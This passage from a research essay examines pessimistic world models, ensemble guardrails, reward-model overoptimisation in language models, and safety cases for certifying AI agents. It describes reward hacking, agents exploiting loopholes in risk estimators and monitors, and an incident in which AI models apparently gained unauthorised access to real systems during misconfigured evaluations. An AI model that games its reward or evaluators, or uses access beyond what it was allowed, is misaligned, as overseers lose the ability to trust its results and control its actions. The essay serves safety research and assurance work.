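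| 0.05 | First and second | 0.002 | Allow | Just under 85% |
| 0.02 | All three | 0.2 | Reject | Just under 94% |

The last column comes from the condition on $\alpha$, with a prior probability of one third for the true theory. The decision changes at $\alpha = 0.03$, which corresponds to a confidence of 91%. Given the same evidence and theories, a builder who accepts 90% confidence can run the program, but one who wants 95% can't, and their bounds differ by a factor of 100.

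If further tests lower the probability of the hidden flaw to 0.01, the builder who wants 95% confidence can drop the third theory and run the program. The simpler rule for independent data would still reject the program, because $0.01 \times 0.2$ is larger than the product for either of the other theories.

With three theories, 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.017. With a million equally plausible theories, it requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00000005. Any single theory with a probability above that is then enough to block an action.

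### When the true theory is missing

Both theorems depend on the true hypothesis being on the list, and the data can't show that it is. Suppose the program behaves like an ordinary script until a certain date and then has an even chance of deleting everything. If no theory on the list includes this, tests before that date will make the first theory look more and more likely. The three probabilities will still add up to 1, and no choice of $\alpha$ will produce the correct probability of deletion, 0.5.

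Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is not among those considered and the observations are independent, belief settles on the theories closest to the truth. Closeness here means how well a theory predicts the observations. Before the date, the first theory predicts the program's behaviour perfectly, so no theory can be closer, even though it predicts none of the danger.

One way to make the assumption safe is to include almost every world model. Cohen and Hutter point out that the class of all world models a computer could in principle simulate is countable, so their theory allows it. Very few people would object that the real world might lie outside that class. But no real computer can work out the probabilities of all those models, and Cohen and Hutter say they gave up tractability to get their result. No one has yet shown how to build a list of models that almost certainly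 contains the truth and that a computer can also search. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the world, so that no single theory has to be right about everything, but finding such bounds is still an open problem.

An ensemble of neural networks is the obvious practical substitute for the list, but it would be a poor one even if each trained network matched one of the three theories with exactly the right probability. In that case, 3% of networks would detect the hidden flaw. Five networks would have only a 14% chance of including one that does, and a builder would need 99 for a 95% chance. The odds are worse for real networks, because they share a design, data and errors, and their training may never produce the third theory at all. The theorems require every hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out, but an ensemble includes only those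 that training happened to find.

The motor whose response levels off above command 1 illustrates the difference. Recordings between −1 and 1 fit both the hypothesis that the response keeps rising and the hypothesis that it levels off. A cautious system with both hypotheses would use whichever predicts the worse outcome at command 3. The ensemble contained only five nearly identical straight lines, all of which predicted that the response keeps rising.

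A wide list of theories can also protect against faulty data. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the sensors record harm. While the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, and a low enough $\alpha$ keeps both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can reject even the first attempt at tampering.

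### A guardrail that rejects nearly everything

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and an unknown subset of the features determines its average payout. That gives 1,024 theories, all equally plausible at the start, and the true one is always among them. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls, but it ends early if a single payout is too high, because the machine explodes. The agent tries to earn as much as it can, but higher payouts are closer to the level that causes an explosion.

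With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few pulls, and the agent died often. In between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer.

For 95% confidence, the theorem requires an $\alpha$ below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005, and at values that small the guardrail forbids nearly everything. When $\alpha$ is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing, although the estimated harm was at or above the true value far more often than the theorem guarantees.

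A guardrail with a high $\alpha$ usually underestimated the danger of pulls with a true harm probability of 0.5. Its good overall record came from safer pulls, which makes that record less reassuring. Mootz and colleagues found something similar in their maze, where a filter met its average target but missed many of the hazards that the block caused.

The experiment shows the trade-off in a world where the hardest assumption holds by design and a computer can list every theory. It is unknown whether a useful middle setting exists for a richer world, and Bengio and colleagues list "upper-bounding overcautiousness" first among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor might help by demonstrating harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's agent. This seems promising for routine work, because every safe demonstration refutes some of the theories that predicted it would cause harm. It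 helps less with work that no mentor can do, which is much of what people hope to get from very capable AI.

### What caution can't replace

Suppose the guardrail can't use its theories to distinguish flawed programs from sound ones, and 3% of all programs are flawed. The hidden-flaw theory then has a probability of 0.03 for every program the agent submits. With $\alpha = 0.02$ the guardrail rejects them all, and with $\alpha = 0.05$ it accepts them all, including the flawed ones, so no degree of pessimism makes it useful. A useful guardrail needs theories that predict which programs are dangerous, and if the AI system writes very sophisticated code, making those predictions may take nearly as much skill as the system itself has.

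Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires. Proving that a program never uses more than a gigabyte of memory doesn't require predicting what its users will type. Similarly, verifying that an AI system sends messages only through one approved channel requires a model of the computer and its connections, but not of the economy. This argument is convincing for narrow requirements, which are common in cybersecurity. It is much weaker for a requirement such as "no action leads to serious harm", because an action can harm people through almost any part of the world.

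Besides a good model, certification requires a way to check a policy against it. Classical model checking explores every state that a system can reach, and even the hopper had $10^{14}$ cells at ten bins per variable. The usual remedy is to merge similar states and allow for the worst member of each group. The bound can still be valid, but it gets looser as the groups get larger. When it is too loose, the system fails verification, which wastes effort without endangering anyone.

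Ammann accepts that older techniques can't handle systems such as a power grid controlled by a neural network, and hopes that learned certificates will. A certificate is a function whose existence implies safety, such as the energy-like quantity that Berkenkamp and colleagues used for their pendulum. Finding one may take a huge search, which AI systems can do, while a small trusted program checks the result. This could greatly extend the range of systems that people can verify. However, it only speeds up the proof and doesn't help establish whether the model is right.

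The broadest objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty, and that a world too chaotic to model would also be too chaotic for an AI system to carry out elaborate dangerous plans. They add that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down. The argument about chaos is weaker, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can inspect. The verifier's model also has to be right about every plan an attacker might try, because the attacker needs only one that works.

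In practice, a guardrail would also have to estimate its probabilities with a neural network, and the agent would be searching for actions that the network approves. Bengio and colleagues ask how anyone could be sure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". This would be another form of model exploitation, with the agent exploiting an underestimated risk instead of an inflated reward, and neither theorem covers it.

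## What happened when ensemble pessimism was tried on language models?

Developers already train language models to score well with a neural network, usually a reward model that predicts how much people would approve of an answer. The language models learn to exploit the network's errors, and researchers have tried to prevent this with pessimistic ensembles. These experiments are the nearest test of pessimistic world models outside robotics. They can show whether an ensemble detects when a search has found an answer that its members overrate. But because reward models don't predict what an answer would do in the world, the experiments can't show whether a pessimistic model would correctly predict the effects of an agent's actions, or how its errors would add up over a thousand steps.

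### Overoptimisation and two remedies

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training fits the scores to the labels through

$$P(y_2 \text{ beats } y_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}.$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison.

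The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the language model itself. It usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's answers drift from those of the original model.

Both methods improve the answers at first. With more optimisation, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes how the answers may become repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated.

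The pessimistic remedies train $k$ reward models and combine their scores cautiously. One takes the lowest score, $\min_i r_i$. The other subtracts the variance from the mean, much as MOPO subtracts its penalty:

$$\tilde r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k).$$

Suppose five reward models all give a sound answer 2.5 points. They give a bad answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 7.0, because the last model overrates it. The bad answer wins on the mean, with 3.0, but loses on the lowest score, which is 1.9, and on the penalised score, which is 1.0 with $\lambda = 0.5$. If all five models overrate the bad answer and give it 7.0, the variance is zero and it wins under all three rules.

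*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives all these rules from one formula, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$. The formula gives the mean score when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is very small. The variance penalty, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, approximates the formula in between. For the answer that fools one model, the full formula with $\beta = 1$ gives 2.2 points, while the approximation gives 1.0, which is below the lowest score. This happens because the variance penalty counts an unusually high score as heavily as an unusually low one.

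### An encouraging first result

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested both remedies using a large reward model in place of human judges. This 7-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels, varying only the random seed. In some runs they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people.

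With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule showed overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. All three raised the final gold score above the average for a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

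*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that an ensemble made of one network with three output layers used less compute than three separate networks and reached a similar gold score.

These are good results for the errors that such a design can detect. However, the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the answers. If it overrates long answers, the small models learn to overrate them too, and long answers count as an improvement in the experiment.

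### When all the models like the same bad answers

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real preference data and varied the ensembles more. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose five members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members all came from the same run.

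The 25 largest reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries, at about 71%. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Their accuracy on familiar data therefore didn't show how differently they would behave under optimisation.

Ensembles helped here too. A larger reward model was used to compare summaries chosen by best-of-$n$ sampling with summaries from the original language model. The chosen summary scored higher 85.3% of the time when it was chosen using a single reward model, 87.3% using the mean score of an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% using the mean score of an ensemble with separate pretraining. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean made little difference, and using the lowest score was worse overall, so most of the benefit came from averaging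 different models, not from pessimism. The searches covered at most 64 answers, compared with 12,500 in Coste and colleagues' experiment, which may partly explain why pessimism mattered less.

Eisenstein and colleagues also used a second judge, a language model that had not seen the preference data. After reinforcement learning, its scores showed more reward hacking than those of the judge trained on the same data as the ensemble. This supports the worry about gold models that share biases with the models they are used to test.

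Some failures persisted even in ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant to be helpful, about 50% of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

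The length problem shows how shared training data can produce a shared mistake. People slightly preferred longer summaries, so every reward model could learn that longer was better. The data contained few very long summaries to show where this stops being true. Reinforcement learning then produced summaries far longer than those in the data, where all the models extrapolated in the same direction, like the straight lines fitted to the motor. The models' shared preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. It may come from the pretraining text or from some other feature that tends to accompany lists.

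### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that no way of combining the judges' scores can reveal an error that all the judges share. Detecting such an error requires outside evidence of quality or an assumption about the errors.

They also calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. For $J$ judges with equally large errors and an average correlation $\rho$ between those errors, the number is

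$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 1.8 independent ones.

In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was right for about 37% of the problems. Selecting answers by the judges' mean score gave a right answer for 10.0% of the problems. Using either the lowest score or the penalised score gave 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Across the full set of panels, ensembles did slightly better than single judges, but no rule clearly beat the mean. Only 3% of the language model's answers were right, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from pessimism.

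Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify the result. Their certificate uses a separate sample with known right answers to set an upper limit on how much the chosen answer's score can overstate its quality. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was never lower than the largest error the scoring scale allowed. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

### A penalty that worked

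Pessimism has done better when the penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is instead of how much an ensemble disagrees about it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and the method subtracts its squared error, times a weight, from the reward.

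They trained the small network on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The table shows how often each rule selected a correct answer from 512 candidates.

| Rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

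On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% with fewer candidates before overoptimisation lowered its score. The penalty prevented most of that decline. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives another penalty based on distance from familiar answers and also reports less reward hacking.

On the two harder benchmarks, though, the best rule was to choose the most ordinary answer and ignore the reward model. Caution worked because ordinary behaviour was comparatively good, as with the survival instinct on D4RL. A mistake that the language model often makes would look ordinary and get almost no penalty.

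### Did conservative training make reward hacking worse?

In the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that caution can backfire. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model on recorded preferences, with $\beta$ set to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. This setting controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, using the mean score of three small reward models as the reward, and separately tracked the share of right answers.

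The damage score is the total amount, summed over training, by which predicted reward exceeds true accuracy after each is divided by its starting value. It was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

According to the paper, conservative training narrows the range of a language model's answers. These answers fall outside the reward models' training data, where the reward models disagree and the language model can exploit them faster. The measurements support only part of this explanation. Disagreement rose with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the answers' variety, measured by entropy, was nearly the same in all three versions, and the most conservative version's answers were the closest to the reward models' training data. The derivation in the appendix also has entropy rising with $\beta$, the opposite of the proposition it is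 meant to prove.

The least conservative version's low damage score may come from an unlucky first batch rather than from less reward hacking. If that batch contained no right answers, the formula would divide later accuracy by a number close to zero, which could explain why this version's gap between predicted and true performance swings to about −3 million. The damage score counts negative gaps as zero, so a gap like this adds nothing to it.

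The paper reports no repeated runs, and three values would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. The weight of the KL penalty in the second stage also depended on $\beta$, so the experiment changed two things at once. Above all, the experiment doesn't test ensemble pessimism, because the reward was the plain mean, with no penalty for disagreement. The result is a reason to check whether a cautious starting point stays safe under further training, but it is weak evidence that caution causes reward hacking in small or large models.

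### World models made of text

A closer test of MOPO's idea would use a language model that predicts what a website or program will do next. *WebWorld* (2026), for example, trains such a model to predict a browser's next state from the earlier states and actions, so that agents can practise without the real web. Its training objective rewards likely predictions and has no uncertainty penalty.

The familiar problems have also appeared with language models. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that they predict the next state of a computer well, but that their predictions deteriorate rapidly over a full procedure. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes "hallucination drift", in which an agent explores states absent from the simulator's training data and the simulator's responses stop resembling any real environment. One safeguard it lists is to restrict the simulator's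 output, for example to web code that a browser can display. This rules out impossible pages, but the simulator can still predict the wrong page.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) makes the comparison a certificate would need. An agent planned its moves in the board game *Diplomacy* inside a language model, and the real game engine then replayed them. The language models were wrong about the effects of moves that nobody had made. A small trained model, used to choose among ten candidate moves, did nearly as well as the engine when it was given the other players' moves, but otherwise it hardly helped.

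No one appears to have published a test of an uncertainty penalty in a learned world model of the web or of software. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) varied the weight of a MOPO-style penalty for a four-legged robot. Policies exploited the model's errors at weights up to 0.5 and did well at 1.0. Repeating this for web pages is harder because two models can describe the same page in different words, so a penalty based on wording would punish harmless differences.

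A fixed list of outcomes avoids that difficulty. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that assigns probabilities to twelve outcomes of a simulated robot's push, including collisions and falls. The robot goes ahead only if the total probability of a hazard is below a threshold. At first the model's hazard probabilities were off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. Shi and colleagues then trained it on truthful judgements about which of two outcomes was closer to what had happened, using the same kind of formula used to train reward models. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the situation being predicted.

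The training objective caused the error, because comparing two outcomes shows which is closer to the truth but not how often either happens. Here the error mostly made the robot reject safe pushes. Shi and colleagues could calculate the probabilities the model would learn from the true probabilities, the judge's rule and the choice of pairs, without knowing anything about the model itself. The members of an ensemble trained this way should therefore converge on the same wrong probabilities and agree with each other.

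## Which errors stay unmeasured when a general AI agent is certified this way?

Shi and colleagues could measure the error in their language model's hazard probabilities because a simulated push had twelve listed outcomes with known frequencies. A company that deploys an AI agent on its computers has no such list. Suppose the agent answers customers, pays invoices and repairs software, and the company wants a certificate that at most one task in a thousand causes serious harm. A builder could train a pessimistic model of the company's systems and let the agent act only where the model predicts no harm. The certificate would then be subject to eight possible sources of error, all of which also apply to the hopper.

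### An error account for two systems

For each source of error, the table gives the number a builder could report, how to obtain it, and the assumption that supports it. The hopper here is the simulated one.

| Source of error | Hopper: number and method | Hopper: assumption | Company agent: number and method | Company agent: assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the state | Zero, because the eleven numbers and the torques determine the motion | The body and floor never change | None; engineers can list files and permissions, but not everything that matters about them | Nothing missing from the list affects harm |
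| Coverage of the data | Share of simulated episodes that reach an unknown pair, by counting | The detector puts the boundary in the right place | Share of past tasks that a detector flags, by counting | The detector picks up the differences that matter |
| Starting conditions | Zero, if the model uses the simulator's own starting range | The robot always starts that way | A rough estimate, from comparing recent tasks with older ones | Next month's tasks resemble last month's |
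| Undetected model error | A limit per step, from held-out transitions | The policy's steps resemble the held-out ones | A limit for harms that engineers can stage in a copy of the system | The copy behaves like the original, and future harms resemble the staged ones |
| Length of operation | 1,000 steps, by design | The error limit holds at every step | Number of actions, from a log | The effects end when the task does |
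| Definition of harm | Exact limits on height and tilt | Falls are the only harm that matters | Exact for narrow rules; none for "serious harm" | The narrow rules cover the harms people care about |
| People and systems that adapt | Zero, because nothing in the simulator reacts | The robot hops alone | None in advance; a trial measures reactions so far | People and software go on behaving as they did in the trial |
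| Fallback | None yet; trials could measure a recovery controller | The trials cover the postures where it takes over | A failure rate, from shutdown and recovery drills | The monitor reacts in time, and the harm is reversible |

For the hopper, the failure bound is the sum of these errors. If 10,000 simulated episodes contain no failure and no unknown pair, and the model's error per step is below one in a million, the total is about 0.0013, or at most one fall in roughly 770 episodes. For the general agent, three of the errors are unmeasured, so the total can't be calculated. The builder can add up the others, but that sum limits the risk only if the three unmeasured errors are zero.

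Part of the contrast comes from comparing a simulator with a real workplace. Several of the hopper's zeros would become nonzero on a real factory floor, because the floor gets wet and people walk past.

### The lines that differ most

A company's state is much harder to write down than a robot's. The model can easily include a file's name, size and owner, but probably not that the file is the only copy of a contract a court will ask for next year. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract description can make verification easier but predictions less accurate.

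Even a detailed description can miss causes. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, an analysis for the University of York, Zou (2026) points out that a model may learn that poor visibility is associated with more collisions. An engineer needs to know the causal effect of reduced visibility on safety. The company's agent could face the same problem when it deletes files. Suppose the company's records show that staff almost never need a file after deleting it, because they check with colleagues first. A model trained on those records predicts that deletion is harmless, but the agent deletes files without checking. More records of the same kind would make the model more confident in its prediction without correcting it. The problem would be solved if the records also showed who had checked each deletion.

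How long the system runs also matters more for the agent than for the hopper. A hopper's episode lasts eight seconds and the next one starts afresh, while the agent's changes stay on the company's computers and become the starting conditions for its next task. If the world model is wrong with probability at most 0.0001 per action, and the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for compounding error guarantees a 90% chance of safety on the first day but only 5% over a month. To keep the risk below 1% for a year, the error per action could be no more than about one in 36 million. Most actions only read information, so a builder might reasonably count just those that change something. If that is one action in a hundred, the permitted error per counted action rises to about one in 365,000.

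The hopper counts as fallen when its torso passes a fixed height or tilt, but "serious harm" has no such limit. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, since people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. An easily measured substitute may track harm well in ordinary use but fail when a system optimises against it. For example, an agent could obey the rule "never delete a file marked important" and still overwrite the file's contents. A rule about the whole system, such as a ban on messages outside one approved channel, can work better, but it doesn't cover a wrong payment made through that channel.

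People also change their behaviour once they are used to a system. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver's intervention, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. (A car that averages one failure per million miles would still complete the distance 37% of the time, so 95% confidence takes about three million miles without an intervention.) The failure rate could rise if other drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

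The company's staff may check the agent's work less carefully after the trial. Suppose one in every 1,000 payments that the agent prepares is harmful, and during the trial a clerk reads them all and catches 90% of the harmful ones. One payment in 10,000 is then harmful and gets through. Six months later, the clerk trusts the agent and reads only one payment in ten. About nine times as many harmful payments now get through, although the agent hasn't changed. Outsiders also change their behavior, deliberately looking for ways around the safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

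The fallback is the one item on which the agent may do better than the robot. Switching off the hopper's torques makes it fall, but a company can often withdraw an agent's access and restore its files from a backup. The company can also practise doing this, and if 300 realistic drills all succeed, the failure rate in such conditions is below 1% with 95% confidence. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose backup systems that follow a smaller set of safety rules and rely on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Withdrawing access is similar, since it doesn't depend on what the agent was trying to do. However, it can't recall an email or a payment, and stopping halfway through a database repair may do more damage than finishing it.

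### When most useful tasks are new

Companies want general agents largely because these agents can handle work they weren't prepared for. A pessimistic model treats such work as unknown. Suppose 800 of the agent's next 1,000 tasks are new and 200 are routine. A strict detector flags all the new tasks and, by mistake, 5% of the routine ones. The agent then completes 190 tasks and halts on 810.

A looser detector might accept 720 of the new tasks and 198 of the routine ones. The agent would be useful, but the model's error limit would apply only to the routine tasks. For the other 78% of completed work, the builder could not guarantee that the probability of harm is below 100%. Most of those tasks may well go fine, but the certificate provides no evidence that they will.

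The strict detector is more likely to halt the agent on longer tasks. If each step has an independent 2% chance of being flagged, the agent will finish a 200-step task without halting less than 2% of the time. The builder also cannot expect novelty to disappear with experience. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations itself, and recommend assuming that conditions in use will drift from those in testing.

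The agent could ask a person whenever the detector fires. This is sensible for a few tasks a day, but with 810 requests per 1,000 tasks, the safety of the work depends mostly on the reviewers, and the certificate would have to include their error rate. Approved tasks add to the data, but showing with 95% confidence that a kind of task causes harm less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 supervised attempts without any harm. For a task done once a year, such as preparing the company's annual accounts, that would take about 3,000 years.

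A better remedy is to describe tasks at a level where they are no longer new. A program the agent has never written before still reads files, writes files and opens network connections. If the agent must write only to one folder, the operating system can enforce this for every program, because the requirement doesn't depend on what is new about the task.

Describing actions coarsely can also hide the danger. At the level of file operations, deleting a duplicate looks identical to deleting the only copy of a contract, so the detector would treat the second as familiar. A builder can always enlarge the known region by leaving variables out of the description. The hopper's model treated a wet floor as familiar for this reason. A coarse description is safe only if the missing details don't affect the harm being assessed, and the detector can't test this because it never receives those details.

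### What every model takes for granted

Suppose the company first tries its agent on a test network that is supposed to have no connection to the outside. Five models of the network put the probability that a certain action causes outside harm at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.1%. The pessimistic builder uses the highest figure, 0.2%. But all five models assume that the network is closed. If there is a 2% chance that it is open, and the action would then cause harm 30% of the time, the real probability is

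$$0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.3 \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7%. The models agree closely because they answer the same conditional question, and none of them includes the 2% or the 30%. Five more models with the same assumption would agree just as closely.

The straight-line models had to extrapolate beyond their data when they made their mistake about the motor, so a detector based on distance from the data could have raised an alarm. The agent's action on the test network, by contrast, may be ordinary, with thousands of similar actions in the data, all recorded while the network was closed.

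Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, and neither it nor its evaluation partner knew this was false. In some runs the model's reasoning identified the systems as real, so a false assumption about the setting can leave visible signs. The incidents didn't test a pessimistic ensemble.

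Backup checks also fail together when they rely on the same false assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two components each fail at most once in $n$ uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in $n^2$ uses. Two monitors that each miss 1% of harmful actions would then both miss the same action one time in 10,000. But suppose engineers measured both rates on a closed network, and neither monitor detects anything when the network is open. If there is a 2% chance that the network is open, both monitors miss at least 2% of harmful actions, about 200 times the calculated rate.

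For any assumption $A$, the full probability of harm satisfies

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid A) + P(\text{not } A).$$

The world model supplies only the first term on the right. The second term is the chance that at least one assumption is false, which can reach 10% with ten assumptions that each have a 1% chance of being false. A first term of 0.1% then adds little to the total. Usually nobody has a good figure for the second term.

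Once someone notices the assumption, the builder can add a model in which the network is open. That model predicts harm 30% of the time, so the ensemble now disagrees sharply, and a pessimistic rule blocks the action until an engineer has checked the connection. Adding models in this way is how a builder applies the requirement that the truth be among the hypotheses, but it helps only with assumptions that someone has noticed.

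### What a certificate should disclose

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already set out such assumptions in assurance cases, which are called safety cases when the claim concerns safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a similar definition for advanced AI, also tied to an operational context.

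An assurance case splits a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. It can also list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. For the company's agent, one smaller claim might be "nothing the agent does during the trial can reach an outside system". The evidence is the network's configuration file, and a possible defeater is that the running network doesn't match the file. An engineer can check for this by trying to connect to an outside address.

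Whoever writes the safety case also has to decide where the system ends. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that a boundary drawn too narrowly excludes things the designer is responsible for, so the safety argument misses some risks, while one drawn too widely makes designers answer for risks they can't control. If the agent wrote a script last month and a member of the company's staff now runs it every night, it is unclear which side of the boundary the script belongs on. Long adds that safety engineers usually consider intended use, not attacks. A certificate for an agent that reads emails from strangers should state whether it covers attacks.

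For each line of the error account, the issuer should give the number or write "none", and should name the method and the assumption. The issuer should also state the share of tasks on which the agent halts, because an agent that hardly acts is easy to certify. If the builder tried twenty detectors and kept one, the issuer should disclose that, since the choice may have favoured a detector that misses useful-looking errors. The issuer should report evidence from simulation separately from evidence from the company's real systems.

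Each assumption then needs someone to check it, a schedule for the checks, and a planned response if it fails. An entry might state that the test network is closed, that a program tries to connect to the outside every hour, and that the trial stops if it succeeds. Zou argues that a deployed system must keep checking whether its assumptions still hold and how safety is affected when they don't. According to Zou, operational assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints often remain outside the world model, and the simulator, the monitor and the safety case may be based on different definitions of acceptable risk. The essay reports no experiments, but its warning applies well to pessimistic models. For example, a detector may label a region "known" because five networks agree, while a reader of the certificate takes the label to mean that the model's error is small.

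Current practice at the largest AI companies is some way from this kind of certification. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is hard. The guidelines appear to contain no quantified bound from a world model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures for alignment training, containment and monitoring, such as manual reviews of training data and tamper-proof records of what agents do. According to the article, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, so even a complete safety case of this kind wouldn't certify the company's agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reported that the company had introduced safety cases.

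Any list of risks, including the eight lines above, is only as good as its coverage. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but worries that they rely on enumeration, and doubts that carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further and argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects companies under commercial pressure to end up with approval for work that is still dangerous. That risk is serious for broad claims about harm, but his argument is less convincing for a claim that an agent can write only to one folder, because an engineer can verify that without understanding the agent.

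Defenders of the model-based approach reply that people can monitor and test an assumption only if it is stated. Dalrymple and colleagues would have a self-driving car check during operation that its world model's assumptions still hold, and switch to a backup if they don't. Anthropic's incidents partly support this reply. Anthropic concluded that carefully validating every route to the internet before the evaluations, and monitoring the logs live, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. But the instructions to the models already stated the assumption, and the evaluations went ahead without an adequate check. Other assumptions are much harder to test. An hourly connection attempt can show whether a network is open, but no comparable test can show that the description of a company's state includes everything that matters.
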